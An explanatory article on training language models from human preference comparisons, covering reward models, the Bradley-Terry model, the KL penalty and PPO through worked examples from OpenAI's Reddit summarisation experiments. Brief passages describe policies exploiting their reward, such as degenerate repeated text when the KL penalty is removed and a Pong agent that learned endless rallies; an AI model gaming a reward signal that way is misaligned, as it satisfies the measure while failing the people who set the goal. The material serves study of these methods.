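# Training language models on human preferences for summary quality, humour and style

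## What is human preference supervision?

Human preference supervision trains a language model on people's choices between outputs. A human rater reads two or more outputs for the same prompt and picks the best, and training then makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the chosen ones. Researchers turned to it for qualities that people can recognise more easily than define, such as whether a summary is good, a caption is funny or a passage is vivid. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which most people first encountered through ChatGPT. RLHF normally comes after pretraining on web text and supervised fine-tuning on selected examples, and the model learns something different from the same piece of writing at each stage.

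A message from the discussion site Reddit, included in a 2020 OpenAI post about training models to summarise, shows the difference. The writer is a 28-year-old man in San Jose, California, who bikes, surfs and snowboards. He likes doing flips off bridges and thinks gymnastics would let him make the same movements in a controlled setting. He asks whether it is too late to start, or whether he can still learn "the ways of the gymnastic jedi".

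OpenAI printed three machine-written summaries under the message. In the first, the writer wants to do gymnastics but is 28, and ends by asking "Is it too late for me to be a gymnaste?!" The second opens with "28yo guy would like to get into gymnastics for the first time", followed by the question of whether it is too late for him given that he lives in San Jose. The third starts "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and continues with garbled accusations and swearing. It came from a model that OpenAI had trained far too hard on raters' preferences. Almost anyone would rank the third last. The choice between the other two is less obvious, because the first has a misspelling, the second has a non sequitur, and neither mentions that the man is already athletic.

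### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so at each step the model spread its probability over 50,257 candidates. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

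$$\rho(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \prod_{k=0}^{n-1} \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

Here ρ is the model and x_k is the token at position k. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of all three together is their product, 0.01. The program generates text by repeatedly drawing a token from the distribution and adding it to the text.

Pretraining adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next, over a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Nobody has to label anything, because the right answers are already in the text. If the gymnastics post is in the collection, the model is trained to predict each word of it, such as "jedi" after "gymnastic" and "Jose" after "San". From millions of such pages, a model learns spelling, place names and slang. It also learns the Reddit custom of ending a long post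 with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a summary of a line or two.

Putting "TL;DR:" after an article gets a summary out of a model that nobody has trained to summarise. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a plain-language account of the work by Ziegler and colleagues, treats every task as text completion. For a summary, the researchers gave the model an article followed by that string and let it continue.

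A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text whether or not the continuation is useful. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then continued with text about an executive order, an internet gambling deadline and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

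### What web text does not teach

The web contains plenty of good summaries and jokes, and a large model can learn from them to write some of its own. It probably also learns a fair amount about what separates good text from bad. Ziegler and colleagues point to earlier work in which a model trained only to generate text could then learn to distinguish positive from negative sentiment using very few labelled examples, so it had already learned the distinction in some form.

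Next-token prediction does not favour good summaries over bad ones. The objective raises the probability of whichever token came next in the source, so a clumsy summary counts as much as a skilful one of the same length. If the man in San Jose had ended his post with a TL;DR about becoming a "gymnaste", a model would have improved its score by learning to expect the misspelling. A perfect predictor would produce good and bad summaries in the same proportions as Reddit users do. The claim that web text does not teach quality is true in the narrow sense that the text contains good summaries but the training objective does not mark them as the ones to aim at.

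### Imitating chosen examples

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same training calculations as pretraining, but replaces the web text with a much smaller set of demonstrations, which are outputs that someone has selected as worth imitating. For its 2020 experiment, OpenAI fine-tuned models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to predict the TL;DRs that Reddit users had written for their own posts.

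For a post like the gymnastics one, this stage trains the model to predict, token by token, the single summary the poster happened to write. Repeating this over many posts teaches the model the task, so it stops drifting into other kinds of web text and reliably produces something of the right length and shape. The choice of examples also sets a standard of quality, but only as high as the examples themselves. The training data contains no second summary of the same post and no sign of which summaries to avoid.

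### Choosing between outputs

A preference comparison consists of a post, two or more candidate summaries, and the rater's choice. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four summaries at a time, reasoning that someone who had already read a post might as well judge several summaries of it. OpenAI showed its raters two at a time in 2020.

When a rater compares the San Jose summary with the garbled one and picks San Jose, both the chosen and the rejected text become evidence, without anyone having to write a summary. The rater also judges each summary as a whole. Lambert makes this the main contrast with fine-tuning, which updates a model one token at a time towards a specific response, whereas preference training trains the model on what better and worse responses look like.

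However, the judgment is only relative. In the current web edition of the same book, Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative. The rater who preferred the San Jose summary to gibberish has not endorsed the idea that living in San Jose is relevant to taking up gymnastics. To teach a model to drop that clause, someone has to compare the summary with one that lacks the clause and choose the second.

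Raters also disagree, even when they share an understanding of the task. When Ziegler and colleagues did their own four-way comparisons for sentiment and Reddit summaries, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A single choice is therefore weak evidence, and the method depends on collecting thousands of them. Researchers then usually fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices, and train the language model to score well on it. During this training, a KL penalty discourages the language model from drifting from its starting point.

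People collect human preferences to train models because it is easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. Researchers used this idea in simulated games and robots before applying it to language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. They had contractors compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ziegler and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2017 paper with Christiano, applied the approach to GPT-2 in 2019, and OpenAI's larger summarisation experiment followed in 2020.

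### Scores, corrections and reactions

People can also judge a text in other ways, and researchers have tried several of them on humour and style.

Absolute scores are the most obvious alternative to comparisons, but they are hard to give consistently. A mark out of seven for the San Jose summary would seem to carry more information than a choice between two summaries, but the same rater might give it a four one day and a five the next. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to make fine distinctions reliably when asked for a number, and their tests on artificial tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Christiano and colleagues had earlier asked people to compare video clips, and found that in some domains comparisons were easier to give than scores and just as informative.

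Some projects still use scores, as when OpenAI's raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 to evaluate finished models. Other projects combine scores with comparisons by asking raters how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". This is still a comparison, and Lambert notes that one early project with an eight-point version reduced the ratings to a plain choice between the two answers before training on them. Others turn separate scores into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one.

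A written correction gives more detail. An editor could identify the faults exactly by striking out the San Jose clause and adding that the man already snowboards. In a 2019 study that Ziegler and colleagues cite, Hancock and colleagues asked people what a dialogue system should have said, then continued supervised training on the replies. Corrections of this kind are demonstrations, and writing them takes longer than choosing.

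OpenAI nevertheless suggested in 2019 that data quality might be easier to check if raters corrected summaries instead of comparing them. Raters comparing two summaries have to weigh different kinds of faults, such as a missing point and a clumsy sentence, and reasonable people weigh them differently. Raters correcting a summary may disagree about its worst problem but still accept that each has found a real one.

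Comparisons, scores and corrections are explicit feedback, because the person giving them knows that the task is to judge. Implicit reactions come from people who are doing something else, such as a reader who types "haha" to a chatbot. These reactions cost almost nothing to collect and may be more honest than a paid opinion, but they are harder to interpret. Votes on Reddit are deliberate, but nobody casts them to train a model. Users may vote up the gymnastics post because they are also 28 and out of practice. That has little to do with how well the post is written, and nothing to do with the quality of a summary of it. The thumbs-up button in a chat program falls between explicit and implicit feedback, because the user means to judge the answer but has no other answer to compare it with.

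### Reference summaries, ROUGE and two datasets

Researchers needed a cheap way to grade summarisers long before anyone trained them on comparisons. The usual method measures how closely a machine's summary resembles a reference summary, which a person has written for the same text. The standard measure is ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation). According to *ROUGE* (2004), the paper that introduced it, the measure counts the units that the two summaries share, such as n-grams (runs of n words), word sequences and word pairs. It has several variants, which count different units.

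Such a count can pick up shared wording but miss a change in meaning, as the gymnastics summaries show. If the first one, with the "gymnaste", is the reference, the simplest version of the measure is the share of its twenty words that reappear in another summary. The San Jose summary contains nine of them, including the run "is it too late for me", so it gets 45%. It gets no credit for "28yo", because the reference has "28". The sentence "It is not too late for me to do gymnastics" also gets 45%, although it turns the man's question into an answer he never gave. Longer n-grams would separate the two somewhat, but they also measure shared wording, whereas a rater would see the difference in meaning at once.

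The early experiments repeatedly use two datasets of texts with reference summaries. The Reddit TL;DR dataset pairs users' posts with the summaries they wrote themselves. The posts are personal and loosely moderated, and OpenAI warned that some contain offensive or biased material, which a model can reproduce. CNN/Daily Mail (often CNN/DM) pairs news articles with short human-written summaries. Its articles are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and very different in style. OpenAI considered the Reddit task significantly harder, and did not consider the reference summaries in either dataset the best that people can write. So when raters prefer a model's summaries to the references, the model has outperformed a Reddit user's quick TL;DR or a news site's summary, but not necessarily a careful summary by a skilled writer.

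## Why not learn quality from internet text alone?

Researchers who turned to human preferences thought the training objective kept models from learning quality from internet text alone, even though the internet holds more good writing than any team of raters could read. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave three reasons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Training a model to predict text treats serious and trivial errors alike, it rewards the model for matching bad examples, and a model that writes on its own strays from the text it learned on. Other writers added that a model trained to imitate learns to write like the typical author rather than the best one, and that people can judge quality in writing that they could neither define nor produce.

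### Serious and trivial errors

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use the same objective, known as likelihood training. For each token a person wrote, the penalty is −ln p regardless of the token's meaning, where p is the probability the model gave that token.

Training a model to predict reference summaries can penalise a harmless change of wording as much as a factual error. One Reddit post in the 2020 experiment came from a woman with two jobs. One boss gave her no shifts for the week because she had forgotten to provide her schedule from the other job. Suppose the reference summary calls the boss "scary" and a model splits its probability evenly between "scary" and "intimidating". The penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. The penalty is the same if the reference says she is "not scheduled this week" and the model splits its probability evenly between that phrase and "scheduled for the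 wrong week", although half of its summaries would then get the story wrong. OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter fine-tuned model made this mistake, writing that she had "been scheduled for the wrong week". Its summary received 7 out of 7 for coherence and 3 overall.

Likelihood training teaches some facts, because knowing what happened in a post helps to predict the words of its summary. But it rewards a gain in guessing synonyms as much as an equal gain in getting the story right. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) attributes many factual errors to wrong associations between names that occur in similar contexts, as if a model moved the gymnast from San Jose to San Diego. It calls such errors unsurprising in models trained only to predict the next piece of a word.

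In 2019 OpenAI's researchers checked the accuracy of 30 summaries of Reddit posts and 30 of news articles from each of several models. When they only prompted GPT-2 with "TL;DR:", 6 of the 30 summaries in each set were accurate. Fine-tuning on the reference summaries raised this to 19 of 30 for news, but only 8 of 30 for Reddit. These were small samples from an old model, but the summaries read naturally, so the model had learned fluency well ahead of accuracy.

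Models may add facts that aren't in the source text partly because they learn to imitate reference summaries that do the same. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where raters had strongly preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary. Ten of those references contained information that was not in the article, probably because the news sites had written them as highlights to appear beside it.

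### Bad examples and typical writers

Imagine a collection of jokes in which 10% are good. If a model produces a good joke with probability q, and we ignore everything about the jokes except whether they are good, its average penalty on the collection is

$$L(q) = -0.1 \ln q - 0.9 \ln(1-q)$$

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.33, when q is 0.1, so a perfect imitator of this collection tells good jokes 10% of the time. A model that told good jokes 90% of the time would have a penalty of about 2.08, more than six times as high, and further training on the collection would make it less funny.

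The summaries show a similar pattern. Raters gave a perfect overall score to 23% of the Reddit users' own TL;DRs and to 20% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on them. The match is only suggestive, because the researchers took the model's most probable token at every step instead of sampling in proportion to the probabilities.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, had already argued that maximum likelihood is the wrong objective when the goal is natural-looking samples. The reason, judging from the formula, is that the penalty grows without limit as the probability of something in the data approaches zero, so training pushes the model to give some probability to everything that people actually wrote. The penalty for spreading a little probability over text that nobody would write is much smaller.

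Cleaning the data helps. The 2020 team started with about three million Reddit posts and kept 123,169, partly by dropping very short summaries, which were usually poor. If a similar filter raised the share of good jokes in the data from 10% to 30%, the perfect imitator's share would also rise to 30%, but it would still be trained to match what the remaining writers typically do.

The writer Gwern, who tried preference training on music and poetry in 2019 and 2020, complains in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* that likelihood training produces average text, like the corpus the model learned from. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) make a related point in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which is that whoever provides demonstrations has to know roughly the best way to do the task, so a system that follows the demonstrations will seldom do far better than people.

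In the news dataset, raters gave the reference summaries an average of 5.54 out of 7, lower than the 6.23 they gave the first three sentences of the article. Those sentences were about 50% longer, and raters tended to reward length, but the sentences still scored slightly higher, 5.68 to 5.54, after an adjustment for length. A model that imitated the references perfectly would therefore do no better than a program that copies those three sentences.

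### Errors that build up

During likelihood training, the model always predicts the next token of something a person wrote. When it generates text, it builds on its own tokens, so a mistake may leave it with a context that never occurred in the data. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) states that the model cannot recover from a single mistake and that the error cascades through the rest of the sequence.

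If each token carried a 1% risk of a slip like that, 62% of 48-token summaries would contain no slips (0.99 to the power of 48), but fewer than 1% of 500-token stories would. This calculation overstates the problem, because people correct themselves in web text and a model can learn to do so too. Still, longer texts leave more room for error. Gwern describes the typical sample of the time as a series of flawless sentences that had little connection to those ten sentences earlier and broke down into "the the the" after a few pages.

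Researchers had tried to fix this without collecting human judgments. One method, scheduled sampling, sometimes replaces human-written tokens with the model's own during training. It contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning contest, but Huszár showed that its objective is inconsistent, so even with unlimited data the model may not learn the right distribution.

Other fixes change how the program picks tokens after training. Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts and extends them, often improves quality but can cause repetition. The 2022 work on factuality proposed drawing from a narrower set of likely tokens as a sentence goes on, because almost any opening can lead to a true sentence but only a few words will keep it true by the end.

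Preference training deals with the problem more directly, because raters judge complete outputs written by the model, including its mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues expected this to matter most for long texts, but their experiment provides little evidence on that because they capped summaries at 48 tokens.

### Judging and writing

The case for asking people rests on what Leike and colleagues call an assumption: for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". By "easier" they mean that it takes less labour or fewer insights. They make an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer requires knowing the correct one. If the answer must include an explanation, judging is usually easier again, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to write.

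People can also judge by standards they cannot turn into a scoring formula. In 2020, OpenAI told its raters to look for six things in a summary: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The earlier ones generally mattered more, but OpenAI said there were no fixed rules for weighing them against each other and that raters would learn to do this through practice and feedback. Jokes are even harder to score by formula, since most people can tell when they find one funny but few could explain why in terms a program could use.

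How much effort judging saves depends on the task. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short video clips. On the podcast Talk RL in 2022, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said that comparing two answers from WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web, might take a rater half an hour. The researchers ended up using only the rater's choice of the better answer, which is one bit of information. They had also collected ratings for coherence and accuracy, but these barely improved the results.

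In their 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues did not test whether raters' time was better spent comparing summaries than writing them. The comparisons took thousands of hours, and the team lacked the resources to spend as much time again collecting high-quality demonstrations and fine-tune a model on those instead. They believed preferences would work better where good demonstrations take great skill or time to write, which is plausible for a short story but less obvious for a two-line summary.

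### How often ROUGE and likelihood match raters

The 2020 study tested whether a cheaper measure could replace the raters. The researchers took pairs of summaries of the same post, both written by the same model, and compared raters' choices with those given by various measures. ROUGE favours the summary that shares more wording with the reference. Log probability favours the one to which a fine-tuned model assigns a higher probability, so it uses the imitation objective itself to measure quality. The table shows how often each measure matched a rater's choice.

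| Measure | Summaries from the 1.3B fine-tuned model | Summaries from the 6.7B fine-tuned model | Summaries from the 6.7B model trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 69% | 71% | 60% |
| 6.7B reward model | 71% | 70% | 62% |
| ROUGE | 58% | 57% | 50% |
| Log probability under the 6.7B fine-tuned model | 62% | 54% | 47% |
| Greater length | 54% | 57% | 56% |

A coin toss between two summaries would match the rater's choice 50% of the time. On the best model's summaries, ROUGE did no better than that, and log probability matched the rater 47% of the time, which is within the margin of error of 50%. Choosing the longer summary would have matched the rater more often than either.

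Some of the decline occurred because two summaries from a good model are often close in quality, which makes them harder to rank. Agreement among the raters themselves fell from 71% to 60% (give or take about six points). The reward model's agreement with raters fell by about as many points as ROUGE's, but it still matched raters about as often as they matched one another, while ROUGE no longer helped predict which summary they preferred.

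The reward model had an advantage because it was trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries. But on news articles, where it had no such training, it still agreed with raters 67% of the time, compared with 55% for ROUGE and 48% for log probability.

The log probability row is the most relevant to internet text. Log probability matched raters 62% of the time on the weakest model's summaries, perhaps because a weak model's improbable summaries are often garbled. As the writing improved, it became less and less useful for telling which summary was better. Calculating it with a larger fine-tuned model did not reliably help.

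Part of this failure comes from length. Every extra token lowers the probability of a text, so log probability favours short summaries. Among the best model's pairs, log probability favoured the longer summary only 30% of the time, while raters slightly preferred longer ones. Averaging log probability per token might have worked better. On these figures, the most probable summary is a poor guess at the best one, though the model may still have learned something about quality.

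### What the early researchers wanted

OpenAI wrote in 2020 that it usually wanted models to give "high-quality answers" rather than imitate humans. It added that imitation can go wrong even when the human text is good, because a model that predicts what a person would say may make something up when it is unsure.

Schulman came to the subject from reinforcement learning, where researchers working with games and simulations usually write the reward into the program. He told Talk RL that outside a simulator, somebody has to look at what the system did and decide whether it was good. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, impressed him with how smart it was, but he found such models hard to put to use because they were "just trying to imitate the training corpus". He saw a big opportunity to improve them by giving them the right objective.

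Gwern advised training a network to imitate human critics instead of experts. Here the reward model is the critic, so people don't have to rate the millions of samples that trial-and-error learning needs. The reward model is still an imitator, but it imitates judgment, so the language model can be trained to match the best of the examples the reward model was trained on rather than the average.

The researchers also studied summaries partly as practice for making more powerful systems safe. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that learning rewards for language would let criteria such as "don't lie" be represented during training. Stiennon and colleagues noted that a made-up fact in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but they expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. They also thought that training a car to imitate human drivers might be much less safe than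 training it on people's preferences about driving.

The two motives are hard to separate. Christiano, who led the 2020 team, later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*) that getting AI systems to do what people want also makes them much more usable. He described RLHF as a simple, natural step that others would probably have taken anyway.

### What a prompt might bring out

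The best objection to all this is that pretrained models predict text well, and to continue both good and bad jokes convincingly, a model has to pick up on the difference between them. Schulman made this point himself on Talk RL, where he described a pretrained model as something like an ensemble of everyone who has written on the internet. To continue a prompt well, the model has to infer what kind of writer produced it, so it will continue a post from the Reddit forum Wall Street Bets very differently from a New York Times article. He thought it probably also tracks whether statements are true, since that helps to predict what comes next.

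Prompting a model trained on internet text for high-quality work might be enough, if people label quality reliably. Suppose a collection of 100 jokes contains 10 good ones, and people have labelled five of the good jokes and five of the bad ones "prize-winning joke". A perfect imitator prompted with that label would tell good jokes half the time instead of a tenth of the time, without further training or raters. But many people introduce terrible jokes as the best they have ever heard, which makes such labels less reliable.

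Gwern considered training a model on rated text and then prompting it with "5 stars:". He guessed that this would probably fail because quality is subtler than an author's style or a genre. A later section covers experiments with prompts, rated text and curated examples.

The objection most weakens the claims about bad examples and typical writers. Both are true of a model that samples from everything it has learned, but a prompt, or fine-tuning on a small set of excellent examples, can shift the model towards the better part of what it learned. The objection also somewhat weakens the claim about serious and trivial errors, since a model may learn to track the truth even though its objective does not specifically reward truth. Errors that build up are a separate problem, because a good prompt does not show the model how to recover from its own mistakes.

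The remaining argument is mostly about what a model does by default, rather than what it has stored. Schulman distinguishes what a model is capable of from what it tries to do. When a raw model is given a question, the most likely continuation may be a joke or a reply from someone who knows little about the subject, even if the model could have produced the correct answer. He argues that preference training at least narrows the range of styles to the best one in the data, where "best" depends on the instructions given to raters. It may also get the model to aim for the truth, though he admitted that this would be hard to verify. Leike and colleagues hoped that, if judging a task is easier than doing it, people could also train systems to do things that nobody can demonstrate.

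The knowledge a language model gains from internet text also reduces the amount of human feedback that preference training needs. The reward model starts as a copy of a language model, so raters do not have to teach it from scratch what vivid prose or a cheerful sentence looks like. Ziegler and colleagues suggested this as a possible reason their style tasks needed so few comparisons.

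## How do raters' comparisons train a model?

In RLHF, raters' comparisons train the reward model, and the reward model's scores train the language model, called the policy at this stage. Raters could not judge everything the policy writes. Ziegler and colleagues collected at most 60,000 comparisons for a task, but the policy wrote two million outputs that needed scores in a training run.

The loop has five steps: sample outputs, collect raters' choices between them, fit the reward model to those choices, train the policy using the reward model, and repeat with outputs from the new policy. Some projects skip the last step.

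### Sampling outputs and collecting choices

For the style tasks in 2019, the program took a short excerpt from a book and had GPT-2 continue it four times. It kept only continuations with a full stop in roughly the right place and cut them off there, so raters saw something like a finished sentence. The rater picked the best of the four, and the program stored the excerpt, the four continuations and the rater's choice.

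An earlier version of the experiment asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which can carry up to 3.3 bits each, compared with 2 bits for a choice among four. Ziegler and colleagues ran into several problems with these ratings. Two good raters could put outputs in much the same order but use different parts of the scale, so their scores had to be adjusted before being combined. Scores also tended to bunch at values like 7 and 8, and a careless rater could get past the quality checks with a simple strategy. As the policy changed during training, raters got used to its new outputs and the meaning of a 7 shifted, which can't happen when raters choose among four outputs without a scale.

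Comparisons can also help when the judge is perfectly consistent. Christiano and colleagues tested this by replacing the human with a program that had access to the true score of every video clip. On simulated robots, a reward model trained on the program's comparisons worked much better than one trained on the scores themselves, probably because the scores varied so widely. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

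### Turning choices into scores

To build the reward model, researchers copy a language model and replace its last layer, which gives next-token probabilities, with one that gives a single score r(x, y) for an output y to a prompt x. The new layer starts with random weights, so its initial scores are arbitrary.

To learn from choices, the model needs a rule that connects scores to preferences. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B as

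$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to give a high probability to the choices that raters actually made. For a chosen output y_w and a rejected output y_l, the loss is

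$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Suppose a rater prefers the San Jose summary of the gymnastics post to the garbled one. If the reward model gives the San Jose summary a score of 1 and the garbled one 0, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. In both cases training raises the score of the San Jose summary and lowers the other, but it pushes the scores almost three times as strongly when the model ranks the summaries incorrectly.

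Stiennon and colleagues used this pairwise loss in 2020. The 2019 experiment needed a version for four options. If b is the number of the chosen option, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x, y_i)}}$$

averaged over all the comparisons. The 2019 paper prints this formula without the minus sign. Minimising the printed version would teach the reward model to give the chosen output a low score, so the minus sign belongs there. With only two options the formula reduces to the pairwise loss.

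Both losses depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change either loss. Researchers therefore choose a zero point after training. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the Reddit users' own summaries averaged 0. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled theirs to a variance of 1, so a gap of 1 no longer means exactly a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring text of the two.

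The Bradley-Terry model implies that raters almost never choose the worse output when the gap in quality is very large, but people sometimes misread or misclick even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that the rater answers at random 10% of the time.

A harder problem is that a single score must reflect everything a rater cares about. A woman planning her wedding wrote on Reddit that she was anxious about shopping for dresses without her mother. One summary covered her worries about the dresses and her bridal party but wrongly said she was unsure whether to try dresses on. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. The scores that best fit this vote are 0.29 apart. Two summaries that were almost equally good in every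 way would get the same gap, so the scores can't show that the raters were weighing accuracy against coverage.

*Lecture 8* of the course based on Lambert's RLHF Book lists other ways preferences break the assumptions behind a single score. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular when the choice is complex. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can fit all three preferences.

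### The KL penalty

The policy starts as a copy of a language model ρ. This was GPT-2 in most of the 2019 experiments, and in 2020 it was a model already fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. Training could simply push the policy π towards the highest scores, but researchers subtract a penalty for moving away from ρ. The full reward for an output is

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

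where β sets the size of the penalty. If the policy is twice as likely as ρ to write a certain summary, the logarithm is ln 2, or 0.69, and the summary loses 0.69β points. The average of this logarithm over everything the policy writes is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models.

KL divergence is measured here in nats. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in probability, just as one bit corresponds to a factor of 2. The best 2020 model ended up 14 nats from its starting point, so a typical summary was about 1.2 million times as probable under the policy as under ρ. Over a 48-token summary, that amounts to making each token about a third more probable. With β at 0.05, the penalty took 0.7 points off the average summary's score.

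Ziegler and colleagues give the penalty three jobs:

- It preserves variety, because a policy that wrote the same high-scoring sentence every time would move far from ρ.
- It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned, where its scores are more reliable.
- In the style tasks it also keeps the text coherent and on topic. The raters' instructions covered only style, so the researchers relied on the penalty for the rest.

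They also ran a test without the penalty, in which the reward came from a program that recognises positive product reviews. The policy produced text like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". GPT-2 would almost never write that, so the penalty for it would have been very large.

The same β can lead to quite different amounts of drift in different training runs, which makes the results hard to compare. For some experiments the researchers therefore chose a target amount of drift, such as 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. The program then raised β, by up to 2% at a time, when the policy was too far from ρ and lowered it when the policy was too close.

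### The ideal policy

The policy with the highest possible average reward, after the penalty, has a simple formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies the probability of each output under the starting model by e^(r/β), which is larger for outputs with higher scores. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible outputs, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

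Take the perfect imitator of the joke collection from the previous section, which tells good jokes 10% of the time. Suppose the reward model gives every good joke a score of 1 and every other joke 0. At a β of 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of good jokes by e², or 7.39, and leaves the others alone. The good jokes then have a weight of 0.739 against 0.9 for the rest, which makes their share 45%. A smaller β raises the share further:

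| β | Share of good jokes | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 10% | 0 nats |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 nats |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 nats |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 nats |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 2.30 nats |

At a β of 0.5, the ideal policy still produces bad jokes more than half the time, because moving further from the starting model would add more to the penalty than to the score. A policy that produced only good jokes would earn an average score of 1, but it would be 2.30 nats from the starting model, for a penalty of 1.15 and a total of −0.15. The ideal policy, which produces good jokes 45% of the time, scores 0.45 with a penalty of about 0.20, for a total of 0.25.

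The formula changes how often the model tells good jokes, but it preserves the relative probabilities of jokes with the same score. If ρ tells one of them twice as often as another, so does the ideal policy. A joke that ρ would never tell keeps a probability of zero. The scores come from the reward model and may not match how funny the jokes are. If the reward model mistakenly gives every pun a 1, the policy will tell more puns, including bad ones. A later section covers what happens when training amplifies such mistakes too much.

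### Training the policy with PPO

Nobody can calculate the ideal policy directly for real text, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible output. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^113 different 24-token continuations. Researchers instead approximate the ideal policy by trial and error.

Both the 2019 and 2020 experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The policy writes a batch of outputs, and the reward model scores each completed one. Another network, the value function, estimates the final reward from the text so far. The advantage is the outcome minus this estimate. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. It trains on each batch several times (four in these experiments),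 which reduces the sampling needed but can change the policy too much. PPO therefore removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its value when the policy wrote the batch. For a token that started at 10%, going above 12% brings no further benefit until the next batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it.

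PPO only approximates the ideal policy. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on a task with a known reward, where they could estimate the ideal policy by sampling many outputs from GPT-2 and reweighting them. After training on two million continuations, their policy received clearly less reward than the ideal policy at the same KL divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap.

### Offline, online and batched collection

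As the policy changes, its text becomes less like the samples the reward model was trained on, so the reward model's scores become less reliable. How projects handle this depends on when they collect the comparisons.

In offline collection, raters judge only outputs from the starting model, and they finish before the policy starts training. This is the simplest arrangement, but it can fail badly. When Christiano and colleagues trained a system to play the video game Pong this way, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. They concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns. With language models, Ziegler and colleagues found that offline collection was good enough for style but not for summaries.

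In online collection, raters judge the current policy's outputs while it trains. In the 2019 version, the program retrained the reward model from scratch 19 times during a run, each time on all the comparisons collected so far. Raters had to supply three-quarters of the comparisons due during the run by its halfway point, and training paused if they fell behind.

Online collection kept the reward model up to date, but it was difficult to run. A bug in the data collection, the reward model or the policy training would stop the whole process, and the researchers often had to switch back to offline collection to find it. Quality control was also harder. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, had to check their work almost immediately, and by the time it identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices.

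Ziegler and colleagues decided that the best compromise was to work in batches. Raters compare a batch of outputs, and the researchers train a reward model on their comparisons. They then keep the reward model fixed while they train the policy against it. The new policy produces the outputs for the next batch. Working this way leaves time between batches to check the raters' work, and it lets the researchers fix one part of the system without running the others.

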